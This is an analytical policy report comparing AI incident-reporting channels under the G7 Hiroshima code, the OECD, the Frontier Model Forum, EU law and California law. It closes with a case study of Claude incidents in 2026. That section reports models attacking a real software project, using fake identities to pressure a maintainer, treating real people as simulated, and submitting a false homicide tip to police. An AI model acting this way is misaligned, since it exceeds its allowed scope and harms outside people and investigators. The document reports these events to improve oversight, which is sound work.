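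They also suggested that developers would benefit from knowing whether and how policymakers might use the filings. A year after the OECD opened the scheme, companies were evidently unsure whether governments were using their answers, so they had little incentive to write carefully about incidents.

Other proposals for improving the framework have also focused on subjects other than incident sharing. In October 2025, a post on the OECD's AI policy site recommended aligning it with related initiatives, starting with the International AI Safety Report, NIST's risk management framework, the series of AI summits and the Singapore Consensus on safety research. None of these is a system for collecting incident reports.

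### Is vagueness the price of taking part?

Defenders of the framework can reasonably reply that so many kinds of organisation answered its questions because the questions were loose. A school, a telephone company and the developer of GPT models could not have completed the same detailed technical form. Of the 24 organisations that Bogen and colleagues studied, 13 described company-wide practices, ten combined these with details of particular models, and one concentrated on its models. A stricter form would have suited some of them and put off others. It might also have put off large companies, since fewer than half of the 17 organisations on the task force filed even the loose version.

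Participants also told the OECD that filing had helped them internally by clarifying who was responsible for what and making departments coordinate. The *Reporting Framework* page of Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications features these benefits prominently. They could well matter in an emergency, because a company that fills in the form may discover that nobody is responsible for telling customers about a failure, and assign someone to do it.

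The evidence for such improvements comes from the participants, who had already spent time on the filing and may have wanted to justify it. Bogen and colleagues asked organisations that had filed whether filing had helped change their policies, but did not publish a tally of the answers. They also warned that people might come to see the filings as a public relations exercise if they do not know how companies apply the practices they describe.

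Salesforce went further in a July 2026 article for the OECD, arguing that publishing all the filings in one place would turn transparency into a competitive advantage and start "a race to the top". This could work for testing or privacy, where a company can show that it does more than its rivals, if customers can compare the answers. But Bogen and colleagues point out that companies may resist comparison if it would expose gaps in their practices. The incentive to be open is weaker still for incidents, because disclosing them can make a company look worse.

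The argument for flexibility is strongest for questions about training data or model testing, which many organisations have good reason to leave blank, and much weaker for questions about incidents. Organisations of any size can say where to report a problem, whom they would tell about it and how soon. KDDI explained where to report a problem in one sentence, and NEC said in three words that it does not publish incidents. Short factual answers like these would not burden a small firm and are easy to compare.

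Specific statements are easier to check, which matters because the OECD doesn't verify filings. Anyone can test KDDI's contact form by sending a message. But NTT says it shares information with "government" without naming a ministry, so an outsider wouldn't know which one to ask.

Bogen and colleagues suggested that organisations could update their answers after a major change, such as a big increase in a system's capabilities or a major incident, instead of on a rigid schedule. Four months later, the OECD kept the annual schedule in version 2.0, so a company that has a serious failure the week after it files can wait until the following year to revise its answers.

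## Four other channels for incident information

In their filings, organisations describe what they would do after an incident. Reports of actual incidents are shared through other channels, if shared at all. The four that matter most for the G7 are a public monitor run by the OECD, an agreement among six large AI companies, and reporting laws in the EU and California. They differ in who reports, what prompts a report, who receives it and how soon, who else can see it, and whether more than one government learns of the incident.

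### The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor

The AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor is a public OECD website that many people still call by its older name, the AI Incidents Monitor. It uses software to find events in the news, so nobody has to report them. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains how this worked in September 2025.

The news platform Event Registry processed more than 150,000 articles a day and grouped those about the same happening into "events". About 1,000 events a day had some connection with AI. A small language model, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, filtered out the ones that seemed irrelevant, and a larger model, GPT-4o, sorted the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. The models then classified the individual articles in the same way, and each event took the most common label among its articles, even if it had first been labelled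 differently. Another model wrote the title and summary from three of the articles, filled in details such as the country and the type of harm, and checked whether the monitor already had the event. The OECD puts the final number of incidents and hazards at about 10 a day in one place and 30 in another.

The software ran daily on events that were one to four days old, so an official in Tokyo could read about a failure in Rome within days of the first press reports, without asking anyone's permission. The cause of a failure often comes out weeks later, but the monitor stopped adding articles to an event after four days, and the OECD warns that the software may treat later articles as a separate event.

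The monitor's bigger limitation is that it relies on the press. If an AI agent corrupts a manufacturer's stock records and the supplier settles the matter privately, there is no article for the software to find. The OECD accepts that its cases are probably only a subset of the total, and it does not verify the articles. The monitor is therefore better for following trends than for learning why a system failed. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* uses it to follow trends, sorting the coverage into 14 themes, such as child safety and cyberattacks.

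Under this method, the monitor did not draw on company filings or government reports, so it included a company's disclosure or an official warning only if news outlets covered it. The OECD's AI website could carry both a company's filing and a monitor entry about that company's product without linking them.

In September 2025 the OECD was developing a way for people to submit incidents directly to the monitor, and it wanted to add court rulings and decisions by supervisory authorities. It may have opened submissions since then, because version 2.0 of its questionnaire for companies gives the monitor's address as an example of where they might share information. Court rulings and authorities' decisions would be more reliable than news stories, but they usually come long after the incident.

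### A common form for incident reports

The OECD already has a form for such submissions. In *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025) set out 29 criteria for describing an incident. They began with 88 criteria from four sources: the monitor, the AI Incident Database, the OECD's scheme for classifying AI systems and its portal on product recalls. They kept the ten that appeared in at least three of the four sources and added 19 to fill gaps, such as who is submitting the report and how much harm the incident caused.

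Only seven of the 29 criteria are mandatory: a title, a description, the AI system's connection with the incident, information about the submitter, supporting material, severity and the type of harm. The date, the country, the name of the AI system and the organisation behind it are all optional. This is reasonable, because a patient who received bad advice from a hospital chatbot may not know whose model it uses. But a government checking whether its own hospitals had the same chatbot would need the optional details most. The framework lets national authorities make more criteria mandatory.

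Governments, campaigners, users, people who suffered harm and the company's own staff can fill in the form. Its severity scale runs from "hazard" to "disaster", so it covers near misses. The form also has room for the company's response and for steps to reproduce the problem, though few companies would want to put those steps on a public website.

Perset and colleagues present the form as a shared format for countries to use alongside their own rules. It doesn't oblige anyone to report. They also suggest working out how the form fits with the reporting framework for the G7 code, but neither version of the OECD's questionnaire asks a company to describe an incident in this format. The European Commission, by contrast, sought to align its approach with both the monitor and the common form in draft guidance on incidents involving high-risk AI systems.

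On the OECD's product recall portal, one of the four sources, anyone can look up recalls that public authorities in 47 jurisdictions have issued or been told about. The portal is close to an incident pool for faulty products such as toasters and car seats. The comparison is limited because recalls are already public when they reach the portal, whereas companies usually want their incident reports to stay confidential.

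### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

Unlike the monitor's contents, those of the Frontier Model Forum's channel are secret and come directly from developers. All the Forum's members signed an information-sharing agreement in March 2025. By May 2026 the Forum had six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Neither Amazon nor OpenAI mentioned the agreement in its answers to the OECD on incidents.

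Members can share information at any time, even if nothing has gone wrong. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, the information must fit one of three categories. The first is vulnerabilities, such as "jailbreaks", which are ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. The second is threats, such as a group trying to break into a developer's systems. The third is "capabilities of concern", meaning abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to develop biological weapons or acting autonomously.

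These categories are deliberately narrow. If a model escaped a restricted test environment on its own, a member could share that as a capability of concern. The hypothetical booking agent described earlier, which deleted 400 hospital appointments in Toronto, would probably not qualify. Patients missed treatment, but a badly designed agent is not a large-scale threat to society, and other developers' security teams would learn little from it.

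The agreement also limits what recipients may do with the information. The Frontier Model Forum lists nine permitted uses, including fixing a company's own weaknesses, improving its safeguards and preparing its incident response plans. None mentions telling a government. The Forum argues that companies share less if they fear that a regulator will penalise them or a competitor will benefit. This concern is reasonable, particularly for a company admitting that its safeguards failed, but the restrictions make the agreement a poor source of information for governments.

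Members seem to use the agreement. In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, and that this had helped them make their models safer. The Forum did not say how many exchanges took place or describe a particular flaw that one company fixed because of another's warning, so it is hard for outsiders to judge how much difference the agreement has made.

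As of May 2026, governments were not receiving information through the agreement. The Forum at first restricted sharing to its members. In February 2026 it planned to try sharing with other frontier AI companies, and to set up channels with governments and others "as needed". In May it was still exploring how to share with governments. Each member can brief a government separately, and some probably do.

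### Serious incidents under EU law

Article 55 of the EU AI Act, quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, requires developers of general-purpose AI models "with systemic risk" to track and document serious incidents. They must report these incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models, and to national authorities as appropriate. The Commission describes models with systemic risk as the most advanced models. The Act applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever it is based, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows.

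The Act doesn't define "undue delay" in days for these models. The deadlines are in a voluntary Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the AI Office published in July 2025. Companies can sign this code, which is separate from the G7 code, to help show that they comply with the Act. Most of the relevant developers have signed. Those that haven't must still report serious incidents, but the specific deadlines don't apply to them.

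The deadlines are in Commitment 9 of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) (GPAI here stands for general-purpose AI):

| What the model's involvement led to | Initial report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of a model's weights | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
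| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU rules protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

The reporting period starts when the company learns that its model was involved, so a developer that takes three months to notice can still report on time. To make such delays less likely, signatories promise to look for incidents in police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases, and to tell users and business customers how to report them. An entry in the OECD's monitor could therefore lead a company to discover an incident that it must report to the AI Office.

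The initial report must cover seven points, as far as the company knows them: the dates, the harm and who suffered it, the chain of events, the model, the evidence of its involvement, the company's response, and any action it recommends to the authorities. The company can add root causes later, in updates at least every four weeks or in a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The Frontier Model Forum has warned that short deadlines produce unreliable reports if companies are expected to have already found the root cause. The EU's staged reports largely avoid that problem. Since November 2025 companies have also had a template with the same points, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*.

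It is less clear which incidents count as serious. The Act's definition, reproduced in the European Union's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents*, requires an incident or malfunction to have led to one of the harms in the first, third or fourth rows of the table. The Code of Practice includes cybersecurity breaches, which the definition does not list separately. If thieves copied a model's weights but had not yet used them, one lawyer could advise the company to report the theft within five days, and another could argue that it was not reportable. Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force* also lists the criteria for reporting serious incidents among the questions the Code of Practice leaves unanswered.

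Near misses do not trigger an incident report, but the AI Office may learn of them through updated safety reports. Signatories write a safety report on each model and must update it if they have good reason to doubt their case that the model's risks are acceptable. The European Commission gives a near miss involving the model or a similar one as one example of such a reason. Companies must then give the AI Office access to the updated report within five business days of confirming it. This is slower than an incident report, and the company decides whether the near miss was important enough to require an update, but the G7 code has nothing as definite.

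The AI Office gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains that developers have had to comply since August 2025 for models released from that date on, but generally have until August 2027 for older ones. The AI Office can now demand documents, examine models and fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The European Commission says it prefers to start with technical discussions and use these powers if the discussions fail. The AI Office may also lack staff. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a study by the think tank Pour Demain, which found the office's planned staffing and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose AI by 2030.

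### How EU reports move between governments

Developers of the most advanced models send their reports to the AI Office and, "as applicable", to national authorities, all of which are in the EU. Of the G7 countries, only France, Germany and Italy could receive a report this way. Commitment 9 doesn't provide for the AI Office to inform governments outside the EU or for the reports to be published.

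The EU has a second reporting duty, for high-risk AI systems such as some hiring tools. Under Article 73 of the EU AI Act (2024), the company that provides the system must report a serious incident to the authorities of the country where it occurred, within at most 15 days. This channel has probably produced very few reports so far, because the Digital Omnibus, a July 2026 law, postponed the obligations for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The postponement doesn't affect the duties for general-purpose models.

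The same law, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), changes who will hear about some of these incidents. When one company has made both the high-risk system and the general-purpose model inside it, the report usually goes to the AI Office, which must then "promptly transmit" the relevant information to the authority in the country where the company or its legal representative is situated. Across the four channels, this is the clearest example of a recipient having to pass an incident report on to a government.

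The government that receives the report may not be the one that needs it most, though. Suppose an American company has its legal representative in Ireland, and its hiring tool wrongly rejects thousands of applicants in Italy. Under the new paragraph, the AI Office would inform the Irish authority. Italian officials may well hear about the incident through other contacts with the AI Office, but the ordinary rule in Article 73 would have sent them the report directly.

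### California's critical safety incidents

Much of the world's frontier AI development takes place in California, so state law applies to many of the most important AI companies. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) created the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which the governor signed on 29 September 2025. It covers "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained or begun to train a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Fine-tuning and other later training count towards the total.

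These developers must report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- Someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or takes them without authorisation, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a model causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to bring out such behaviour.

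The threshold for a catastrophic risk is very high. The term means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. CalMatters (2025) reports that critics complain the definition leaves out disinformation, discrimination and environmental harm.

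California and the EU therefore treat some important cases differently. If someone steals a model's weights and nobody is hurt, the EU Code of Practice suggests reporting the theft within five days, while the Californian act doesn't require a report unless the theft qualifies in some other way. If a model deceives its developer and causes no harm, the developer may have to report it in California, but probably not as a serious incident in the EU.

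A developer must report an incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The act doesn't specify whether this includes foreign authorities. A company whose model had put people in Osaka in danger could reasonably conclude that it should call the Japanese police, but it might also conclude that it need not.

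The office's form has to include the date, why the event qualifies, a "short and plain" description, and whether it involved the company's internal use of a model. The company doesn't have to analyse the cause, which the EU Code of Practice eventually requires. The public can also report incidents, and Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* web page links to a confidential portal for both companies and the public. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also send the office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, by default every three months or on another reasonable schedule they set.

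The act gives more detailed rules on confidentiality than Commitment 9. Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, because legislators thought that publishing them could threaten public safety or interfere with the response. Officials may, but need not, send reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies. Before sending one, they must "strongly consider" any risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security. Foreign governments are not on the list of recipients. The federal government could presumably warn another country about an incident it learned of from California, but the act has no procedure for that.

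From 1 January 2027, the office must also produce an annual report with anonymised, combined information about the incidents it has reviewed. Foreign officials might learn from it how many serious events occurred, and perhaps what kind, but they would not learn which model to check. Because the threshold is high, the first report may contain very little.

A large developer that fails to report an incident risks a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. That is small compared with the EU's maximum of 3% of worldwide turnover, which would come to billions of dollars for the largest companies. California may also stop receiving some reports, because its Office of Emergency Services can allow developers to follow an equivalent or stricter federal rule instead, even if that rule doesn't require them to report to the state.

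### The pharmacy case in the four channels

The earlier invented case of the British developer shows how much the channel matters. The developer's update mixed up two units of measurement and put six customers of an Italian pharmacy chain in hospital, while a hospital group in Japan was running the same update. The developer told the UK AI Security Institute three weeks later.

If the model counted as one with systemic risk and the developer had signed the EU Code of Practice, three weeks would be too long. Six people in hospital would very probably count as serious harm to health, so the developer would have to report to the AI Office, and possibly to an Italian authority, within 15 days of learning that its model was involved. In a later report, it would have to explain the cause, including the relevant inputs and outputs.

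The developer would have nothing to report in California, because six people is far below the threshold of 50 and the model did not escape anyone's control. The Frontier Model Forum wouldn't help either, since the developer isn't a member and a mistake with units doesn't fit well into any of the three categories.

So of the four channels, only the OECD's monitor could alert Japanese officials. If Italian newspapers covered the story, it might appear there within a week. The hospital group's safety would then depend on whether a journalist had found out about the patients, whether the articles named the model, and whether someone in Japan happened to check the monitor.

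### Beside Action 4

| | Action 4 of the G7 code | OECD monitor | Frontier Model Forum agreement | EU rules for the most advanced models | California's act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Developers, voluntarily | News outlets; direct submissions planned as of September 2025 | Six member companies, voluntarily | Developers, by law | Frontier developers, by law; the public may |
| Trigger | Not specified | Press coverage of an incident or hazard | None needed; information must fit one of three categories | A serious incident | A critical safety incident |
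| Recipient | Industry, governments, civil society, academia and the public | The public | Other members | AI Office; national authorities as applicable | Office of Emergency Services; another authority in an emergency |
| Deadline | None | None; daily updates | None published | 2 to 15 days in the Code of Practice | 15 days, or 24 hours in an emergency |
| Who else may see it | Not specified | Anyone | Nobody outside the membership, as of May 2026 | No provision for publication in Commitment 9 | State and federal bodies; the public sees only combined data |
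| Does it reach another government? | No provision | Any government can look | No, as of May 2026 | Only within the EU | The US federal government, if officials choose |

The code leaves seven matters open: the definition of an incident, the severity threshold, the deadline, the exact recipient, the form of a report, confidentiality, and whether governments pass reports on. The EU rules cover the first five, though with some doubt about the definition, and provide for limited sharing among EU governments. Commitment 9 has little on confidentiality beyond letting companies remove information where other EU law requires it.

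California settles the first six, but its threshold is so high that most incidents under the OECD's definition would not qualify. Its only provision for passing reports to other governments allows, but does not require, officials to inform the federal government.

The OECD supplies a definition, a detailed form and a severity scale that any government could use to set a threshold. The monitor is open to every government, so none has to pass anything on, but contributing is voluntary. The Forum's agreement supplies named recipients and strict rules on use, which are the parts a company would probably care about most before admitting a failure.

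A government could not simply combine information from the four channels. An official counting serious AI failures in a given month would find some in the press, some in confidential reports to the EU and perhaps a few in reports to California. The channels' definitions differ, and the OECD's form does not require the name of the AI system, so the official might not be able to tell whether two reports described the same event.

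## A test case: the Claude incidents disclosed in October 2026

In October 2026 Anthropic published accounts of two sets of failures by its Claude models. In the first, a model that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing acted against a real software project. In the second, models took unintended actions on real websites, some run by American government agencies. The incidents work as a test case because Anthropic has filed under the G7 code twice, the UK and the US both helped write the code, and enough dates are public to work out roughly who learned what and when.

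### The British test

The institute is part of a UK government department. In July 2026 it set AI agents a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network and ran it 122 times with seven models. It deliberately gave the agents internet access and switched off the filters that developers use to prevent hacking. In ten runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 actions against real people and organisations outside the test. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious sequence, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure a maintainer, who refused the code.

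This began on 25 July. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring detected unusual data leaving a test system, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour. Before publishing anything, AISI told GitHub, which hosts the project, and worked with it to notify the users the model had contacted. It also contacted other affected parties. AISI gives no dates for these notices, but it published its account on 4 August, so GitHub heard within a week of the discovery.

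The usual order of reporting was reversed here, because a government body found the problem in its own test and the developer needed to be told. The institute also doesn't say when it told Anthropic. Anthropic knew by 4 August, when it said it looked forward to working with the institute to learn more (quoted in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing*, 2026).

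Anthropic took another 80 days to publish its own analysis. On 31 August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) said the company was examining the incident in depth. The company's next assessment, on 9 September, covered four other incidents and left the British one for later. On 23 October, the company and the institute published separate investigations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the unsanctioned actions occurred in nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs.

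The wait did little damage, since the basic warning had been public since August. The October papers were about causes, which take longer to establish. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes the institute's experiments with simulated copies of the original test. Mythos 5 often wrote in its reasoning, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when the researchers asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models produced similar results, so the findings matter to any government that tests advanced models.

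### The websites

The second disclosure, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), came on 9 October. It describes four kinds of behaviour: running commands on someone else's server, submitting sensitive forms on real websites, reaching data behind a fee or an access check, and getting round limits on a tool for reading web pages. The company said the cases had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than the cybersecurity incidents it had reported in the summer. It did not name the organisations involved and gave less detail than it otherwise would have, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

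One of the organisations soon identified itself. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (2026) explains that on 18 July, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page belonged to a Philadelphia police site that collects information about unsolved murders. Slashdot's *Claude Sent Police a Fake Murder Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's account, which says the instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data and submitting anything destructive, but not submitting forms. The model wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near the scene, left the name and contact fields empty, and submitted the form.

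Anthropic told the police about the tip on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*. The police searched the site's records, found the tip, and confirmed that it had gone to spam and never reached investigators. They had held it for 81 days without knowing that an AI model had written it, and only Anthropic could have told them. If the spam filter had let it through, detectives could have spent those weeks looking for a witness who didn't exist.

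Authorities criticised Anthropic for taking two months to report the incident, according to an AFP story quoted by Slashdot. The gap was closer to three months, but much of it may have passed before the company knew. *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (Mitchell, 2026) cites a TechCrunch report that Anthropic discovered the tip more than two months after the model sent it. If that is right, Anthropic found the tip after 18 September and told the police less than three weeks later. The exact date of discovery matters a good deal for judging the company, because it would show whether Anthropic took two days or 19.

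Anthropic had been looking for incidents during this period. It first searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found the three incidents that it disclosed on 30 July. That search missed some transcripts, and in August the company found a fourth incident, from January. It then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that this turned up no other cases of similar or worse severity. A false tip is much less serious than a break-in, so this one could easily have been among those transcripts without changing that conclusion. It is unclear which search found it.

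The legal deadlines in the EU and California start when the developer discovers an incident, so such deadlines would not have got the news to Philadelphia much sooner, but better monitoring might have. The British institute noticed its problem within three days because data was leaving its system suspiciously, whereas a single web form sent during a routine exercise probably set off no alarm.

The other government cases are harder to date. *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* (Cross, 2026) reports that agents sent 20 incomplete visa applications to the US State Department in May and August, after practice versions of the forms failed to load. The article comes from a minor news site and needs better confirmation. If it is correct, the earliest forms reached the department more than four months before Anthropic's public account.

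| | British test | Philadelphia tip | Visa forms, as reported by Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event | 25–28 July | 18 July | May and August |
| Detection | 28 July, by the institute | After 18 September, by Anthropic, according to TechCrunch | No date given |
| First notice to those affected | GitHub by 4 August; no dates for others | 7 October | By 9 October |
| Notice to authorities | The institute is a government body and found the incident itself | Police on 7 October; White House by 9 October | Agency and White House by 9 October |
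| Publication | 4 August; further analysis on 23 October | 9 October | 9 October, without naming the agency |

### How officials reacted

*AI Agent Sends Fake Unsolved Homicide Tip to Philadelphia Police* (Rosenberg, 2026) reports that Philadelphia police officials met representatives of Anthropic after learning of the tip. The department said in a public statement that technology companies must take all appropriate steps to keep their systems from submitting false information to law enforcement.

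The White House went further. In a statement to Axios, reproduced by Slashdot, its Super Intelligence Force, a task force President Trump created on 4 October, said that notifying and fixing such incidents "is not optional" and called it a national security obligation. Cross adds that companies must disclose unauthorised behaviour by their agents immediately and cooperate with law enforcement. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) instead describes the intervention as a directive to companies to secure their systems, which is a different demand. Within a week of its creation, the task force was demanding something the G7 had only asked AI companies to "work towards", though it is unclear what law, if any, it was relying on.

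In the British case, the government explained its own conduct as well as the model's. AISI said it had not reconsidered open internet access quickly enough as models improved, and that nobody had built live monitoring for the test. It promised tighter network controls, live monitoring and checks that its tasks could be solved in the intended way. It also planned a review by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models.

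### Whether the two governments told each other

It is unclear whether the British and American governments told each other about either case. In its August account, AISI mentions contact with GitHub, other affected parties, Anthropic, OpenAI and METR, but not with the US government. Its closest reference is to a joint call for better security in general by the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance that includes both countries. On the American side, Anthropic said it had briefed the White House and notified each agency involved. Neither statement rules out a private call between officials, and in the British case one seems quite likely.

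There is also no record of the OECD or the code playing a part in these notices. The institute's August account mentions neither, and Anthropic's statement about whom it had notified covers only American bodies. The OECD's incident monitor may well have picked up both stories, but only from the press.

Publication achieved some of what an exchange between governments would have achieved. From 4 August, anyone in Washington could read about the British test. The institute also published lessons for other testers, and in its October findings it recommended that they treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation.

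However, in the British case a week passed before publication. The institute wrote that open internet access and disabled filters had been common practice in such tests. If a Canadian government laboratory had been running Mythos 5 the same way on 30 July, it would have had good reason to want a call that day, before its own agents contacted anyone. AISI doesn't mention warning other testers before it published. In its defence, a week is fast, and its staff were still reading through the runs to find out what had happened.

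The website cases have a different gap, a lack of detail. British visa officials might have wanted to know whether agents had sent them similar forms. Anthropic's account would have alerted them to the type of behaviour, but it did not name the American agencies, so the officials could not have learned from it whom to ask in Washington. Those agencies had a reasonable interest in not publicising their weaknesses. A confidential message between governments could have protected that interest and still helped the British officials.

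### What Action 4 would count as adequate

The body of Action 4 covers both cases, as safety risks or dangerous capabilities, although a narrow reader could argue that neither was an incident. Under the OECD's definitions, both are probably closer to hazards than incidents. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, although some actions had limited effects. The Philadelphia tip went to spam. Anthropic wrote that the runs "impacted real people and organizations", which sounds more serious than AISI's finding but is compatible with it.

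It is also unclear how to count incidents under the code. A developer could count the British test as one incident, ten runs or 19 actions. The institute treated it as one security incident and stressed that the 19 actions were not separate incidents, but the code would allow a developer to count them together or separately.

In the British case, the institute did most of what Action 4 describes, although the code is not addressed to it because it tests models and does not develop them for release. It told those affected, published an account a week after the discovery, and later published a technical study. The code does apply to Anthropic, which is a developer. But the public authority most obviously concerned already knew about the incident, and the public had the institute's account. Anthropic could plausibly have met Action 4 with its statement of 4 August and some cooperation with the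 investigators, so its 23 October assessment went beyond what the code required.

Anthropic had to report the website incidents itself. It notified the agencies, briefed the White House and published an account, and these steps together cover "relevant public authorities" and the public. Leaving out names fits the word "responsible". Action 4 sets no deadline, so the 81 days in the Philadelphia case don't count against the company under it. Nor does the absence of any stated notice to a foreign government.

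Anthropic could also have done much less. It could have published one sentence saying that a model had submitted a form on a public website, and never contacted the police. Critics could fairly object that the police were a relevant authority. The company could reply that the tip had caused no harm and that it had not thought a notice appropriate, and the text of Action 4 would give critics little basis for a rebuttal. On the facts of these cases, a company that tells the police and one that decides not to are in the same position under Action 4. The Record wrote in August that disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic had raised questions about disclosure standards across the industry.

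### What question 3 would count as adequate

Question 3 of version 2.0 covers receiving and sharing reports. Based on these cases, Anthropic could truthfully answer "both", because it worked from an incident that the institute had found and later sent its own notices. It could have given the same answer if it had told the police on 19 July, or if there had been no tip.

The grid in 3A would gain a tick beside "public authorities", probably in the column for access that is "ad hoc/as relevant". The tick would be accurate for the Philadelphia notice, but it would be equally accurate for a notice sent after two days.

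The written answers are more promising. In 3B, on who gets access and when, Anthropic could write that it tells any public body in any country whose website its models have affected within five days of finding out. The Philadelphia police could then compare that promise with what happened, if Anthropic also disclosed when it found the tip. In 3D, it could add that its notices include the date, the model and the text the model submitted, which is roughly what the police needed to find the tip in their records. But the OECD would accept a much vaguer answer to either question, such as that the company informs relevant parties according to its internal policy and the level of risk.

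## Why no incident pool among governments followed

A full answer to question 3 would describe how Anthropic handles incident reports, but it would not include the reports themselves. Other governments would need an incident pool to read those, and there is no public sign that the Hiroshima AI Process has produced one.

### What governments have announced

If the G7 governments had set up a pool, they would probably have announced it. They would have had to decide who could contribute, who would run the database and how to protect companies' information. G7 ministers publicise much smaller things. In their Paris declaration in May, they announced a self-assessment tool for small firms that want to use AI but did not mention incidents (G7, 2026).

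In 2024 and 2025, G7 ministers and leaders also dealt mostly with the OECD questionnaire when they discussed the Hiroshima AI Process, judging by the passages CAIDP quotes from their statements. Leaders discussed incident sharing at the Évian summit in June 2026, but their final texts did not mention the process, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*.

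| Date | Text | Content on the Hiroshima AI Process |
|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Ministers' declaration, Trento | A plan for tools to monitor how organisations apply the code |
| October 2024 | Ministers' statement, Cernobbio | Discussion of the questionnaire's pilot |
| June 2025 | Leaders' statement, Kananaskis | A plan to use the process to build trust, within a roadmap for adopting AI |
| December 2025 | Ministers' declaration, Montréal | Support for continued use of the questionnaire; a request that the OECD make filings easier to understand |
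| March 2026 | Friends Group action plan, Tokyo | Workshops, seminars, websites, studies of national rules, training |
| May 2026 | Ministers' declaration, Paris | Praise for the revised questionnaire; support for promoting it |
| June 2026 | Leaders' texts, Évian | None |
| October 2026 | Chair's statement, online ministers' meeting | The questionnaire as one of several existing efforts to use |

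The closest item to an incident pool in the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group's plan comes from Singapore. Its media regulator offered to lead a session on the risks of AI agents and invited participants to suggest case studies from real deployments for its guidance on agents. Some of these case studies might describe failures, but officials in other countries could not rely on them to learn about faults.

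Better evidence is that leaders were still asking for incident sharing in the autumn of 2026. On 21 September, supporters of tighter control over frontier models urged governments to share reports of serious safety incidents. On 28 October, Lawrence Wong, Singapore's prime minister, proposed a voluntary pilot for exchanging reports of failures and near misses across borders, according to EconoTimes' *Wong Proposes Voluntary Pilot to Share Cross-Border AI Incident Reports* (2026). Singapore belongs to the Friends Group, so Wong would have had little reason to propose a pilot if the group already ran something similar. Finland and Norway, which hosted the meeting where Wong spoke, said expert talks would follow, but they gave no timetable and did not say that anyone had accepted the pilot.

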